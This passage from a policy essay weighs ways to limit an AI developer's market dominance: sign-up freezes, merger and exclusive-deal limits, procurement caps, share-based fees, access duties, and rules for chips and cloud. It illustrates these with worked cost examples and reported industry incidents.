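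Lee and colleagues describe Hugging Face as a site that open-weight models almost have to pass through, and cite Gorwa and Veale's argument that regulators could use such sites as access points. Hugging Face could stop distributing a model, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using and copying it.

A government could build its own central system and require every request to go through it, which would give it exact usage figures and the power to block anyone. But hospital records and company secrets would also pass through that system, and a fault in it could cut off every developer at once. A cap meant to reduce dependence on any one developer would then create dependence on the central system.

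The practical option is for a government to order the developer to stop taking new customers, then inspect its records and fine it if it disobeys. Governments can already restrict access to models. For example, Claude Fable 5 returned to Vercel's gateway on 1 July 2026 after a three-week suspension under export controls. But a sign-up freeze is more complicated than a suspension because someone has to work out which customers are new.

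### What a freeze would do to customers

A business that can't buy the best model may get worse results, unlike someone turned away by PhonePe. Suppose the leading model handles 95% of insurance claims correctly and the next best handles 90%. An insurer with 100,000 claims a month would have 5,000 more errors to correct if it had to use the second model. Correcting them at $30 each would cost $150,000 a month.

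If a freeze stopped the leader from taking new customers, a new company would face extra costs that older competitors with existing contracts would not. A freeze meant to help new AI developers could therefore hold back new companies in every industry that uses AI. A partial freeze like NPCI's would only reduce the number of businesses affected.

Customers turned away by a freeze might not go to a small developer either. Vercel found that buyers first decide how capable a model they need and then compare prices among models at that level. Most of A's would-be customers would probably choose another expensive model, perhaps from another very large company.

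Fable 5's suspension gives a rough idea of who would be affected by a freeze on new customers. When the model became available again, daily use returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. A freeze would have kept those teams out. Some of the earlier users had presumably found a substitute, which suggests that losing access for a few weeks was bearable. But use of the model was also growing quickly, so many of the new teams might have arrived in July even without the suspension.

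**Intermediaries.** NPCI can identify new users because each one links a phone to an app. But a business may buy AI through a cloud provider, a gateway or a finished product, and may use many models at once. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average. A coding tool with an existing contract could add a million users without opening a new account with any developer.

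A freeze would have to cover those users too, or the developer would keep growing through resellers. Developers can already exclude an intermediary's customers in some cases. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic had restricted the use of its models by xAI, a competitor, through the coding tool Cursor.

A developer could easily abuse that power during a freeze. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was cutting off direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic said it had to give its limited capacity to lasting partners, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said that selling Claude to OpenAI would be "odd". Anthropic also had a competing coding tool. Under a partial freeze, a developer could reject customers that competed with it and blame the cap, unless the regulator decided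 which customers to admit, perhaps by lottery or in order of application.

**Foreign developers.** PhonePe can't take its UPI business to another country, but a foreign AI developer might leave a small market rather than accept a cap. Suppose it earns $100 million a year in a country and a cap would reduce that to $60 million. Leaving would lose it the remaining $60 million. But if it expected ten more countries of the same size to copy the rule, and expected to lose $40 million a year in each, it might leave anyway to discourage them.

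If a developer left a country because of a cap, its existing customers would lose the service that a freeze is supposed to let them keep. The OECD warns that countries relying on imported AI are exposed to disruptions and selective access. The United States or the European Union could impose a cap with much less risk, because few developers could afford to leave either market. Smaller countries would be safer if businesses there already ran open-weight models on local computers, since a departing developer could not take those models back.

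### Milder designs

Limits on mergers would avoid most of these problems, because regulators could block a deal without forcing a company to turn away customers. But AI companies can get much of what they want from a merger without buying another company outright. Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other key staff and to license its technology, and another company bought what was left. A merger limit would have to cover hiring and licensing deals like this.

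Limits on exclusive deals would keep supplies open to other companies. For several years, Microsoft was the only cloud provider for developing OpenAI's models. Ramzanali and Rajan also cite a Federal Trade Commission finding that one large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for leading chips to serve a developer it had partnered with.

Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that such partnerships are mostly an efficient division of labour in which large platforms supply money and computing power to specialist developers. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* makes a related case against outright bans on mergers and business practices, and says ordinary antitrust law can deal with abuses after they happen. Both arguments are stronger for investment than for exclusive deals. Anthropic has taken money from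 several cloud companies and still sells through the three largest, so a ban on exclusive deals need not stop developers from raising money.

A government could also limit how much of its own AI budget goes to any one developer. It could measure each developer's share from its own bills, and private customers could still buy whatever they wanted. It would have to check which models its contractors use, though, since ten suppliers might all use the same one. Hospitals and tax offices could keep a second model tested and ready, which would help in an outage even if they rarely used it. The limit would force some offices to use a weaker model, so the government should allow exceptions where the difference in quality is large.

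A fee that rises with market share would let the leader keep growing but make growing more expensive. In the invented market, A earns $450 million a month, $150 million more than it would with a 30% share. A 10% fee on the excess would cost it $15 million a month. If the government gave that money to C and D, their combined revenue would rise by nearly 6%. A could raise its prices to cover the fee, but its rivals would not have to raise theirs. A government could achieve something similar by offering less subsidised computing time to larger developers.

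Either version would still need a reliable measure of market share, but a mistake would do less harm than under a freeze. A developer wrongly placed at 31% would pay a small charge and would not have to turn anyone away.

### Access duties

An access duty is the kind of non-discrimination rule that Korinek and Vipra favour. Ramzanali and Rajan would apply it to the price, speed and quality of service from every developer that sells access to its models. A developer could still charge more for faster service, and refuse customers for reasons such as fraud or security. Ramzanali and Rajan write that this rule would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) makes much the same proposal.

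Applying the duty to every developer removes the need to measure market share, but a start-up with 1% of the market would face the same rules as Google. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) would instead apply it only when evidence shows that other companies depend on a developer. The paper looks for high switching costs across many products, a lasting lead in performance over close substitutes, and a developer that sells applications that compete with its customers' products.

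The proposal also includes a way to detect unfair treatment. Suppose 95% of requests from a developer's own coding tool finish within 2 seconds, while similar requests from a rival's tool take up to 2.4 seconds, a gap of 20%. Auditors would investigate a gap above about 15% that persisted over a rolling seven-day period, after allowing for innocent causes such as distance from the data centre. They would also check whether the developer's agents steered users towards its own services. Penalties would depend on the developer's revenue from running models.

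The economic case for this duty is strongest when one developer is far ahead. A companion paper, *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), shows mathematically how a developer could profit by giving rival applications worse service, but it assumes a single dominant developer. In April 2026, businesses had three major suppliers, so a developer that treated its customers badly could lose them to the other two.

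A market share threshold could still serve as a simple trigger for audits. If the leader's share soon fell below 30%, the regulator would have imposed some unnecessary paperwork but would not have kept anyone from using the best model. A threshold is therefore much safer as a trigger for access duties than as a limit on sales.

| Design | Main information needed | Harm it could reduce | Harm it would leave |
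|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up freeze | Market shares and a list of new customers | Dependence on one developer, slowly | Control of chips and cloud |
| Limits on mergers and exclusive deals | Details of each deal | Growth of private power through deals | Dependence on a developer that grew by itself |
| Procurement limits | The government's own bills | Outages and shared errors in public services | The same risks in private companies |
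| Fees or subsidies based on share | Revenue by developer | Weak competition and high prices | Most outages and shared errors |
| Access duties | Prices, speed and refusals | Unfair treatment of rival applications | High prices for everyone; dependence |

### Limits at the chip and cloud layers

None of these designs protects model developers from their suppliers unless it also covers chips and cloud. If three developers each had 30% of a country's AI use and rented from the same cloud, one fault there could stop 90% of that use, even though the market would look well spread under a cap on models. Hospitals and banks would need services that could move to a second cloud, and regulators would need to test the move.

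Unfair access to computing power also needs a remedy at its source. The OECD warns that large or vertically integrated companies could get chips on preferential terms, and that cloud providers could use bundling and special prices to extend their power into AI. Requiring cloud providers to allocate scarce chips fairly would help small developers more than capping the market share of whichever model is currently popular. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that regulators in Europe and the United States are already investigating the risk of monopoly in key parts of the AI industry.

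Chips would be easier to regulate than tokens in one respect. They are physical goods that a few companies sell in large orders to known buyers, so a regulator could see a sale and block it before delivery. But only a government with authority over the seller or the buyer could do that. The US government has that authority over Nvidia's sales to the largest American cloud companies.
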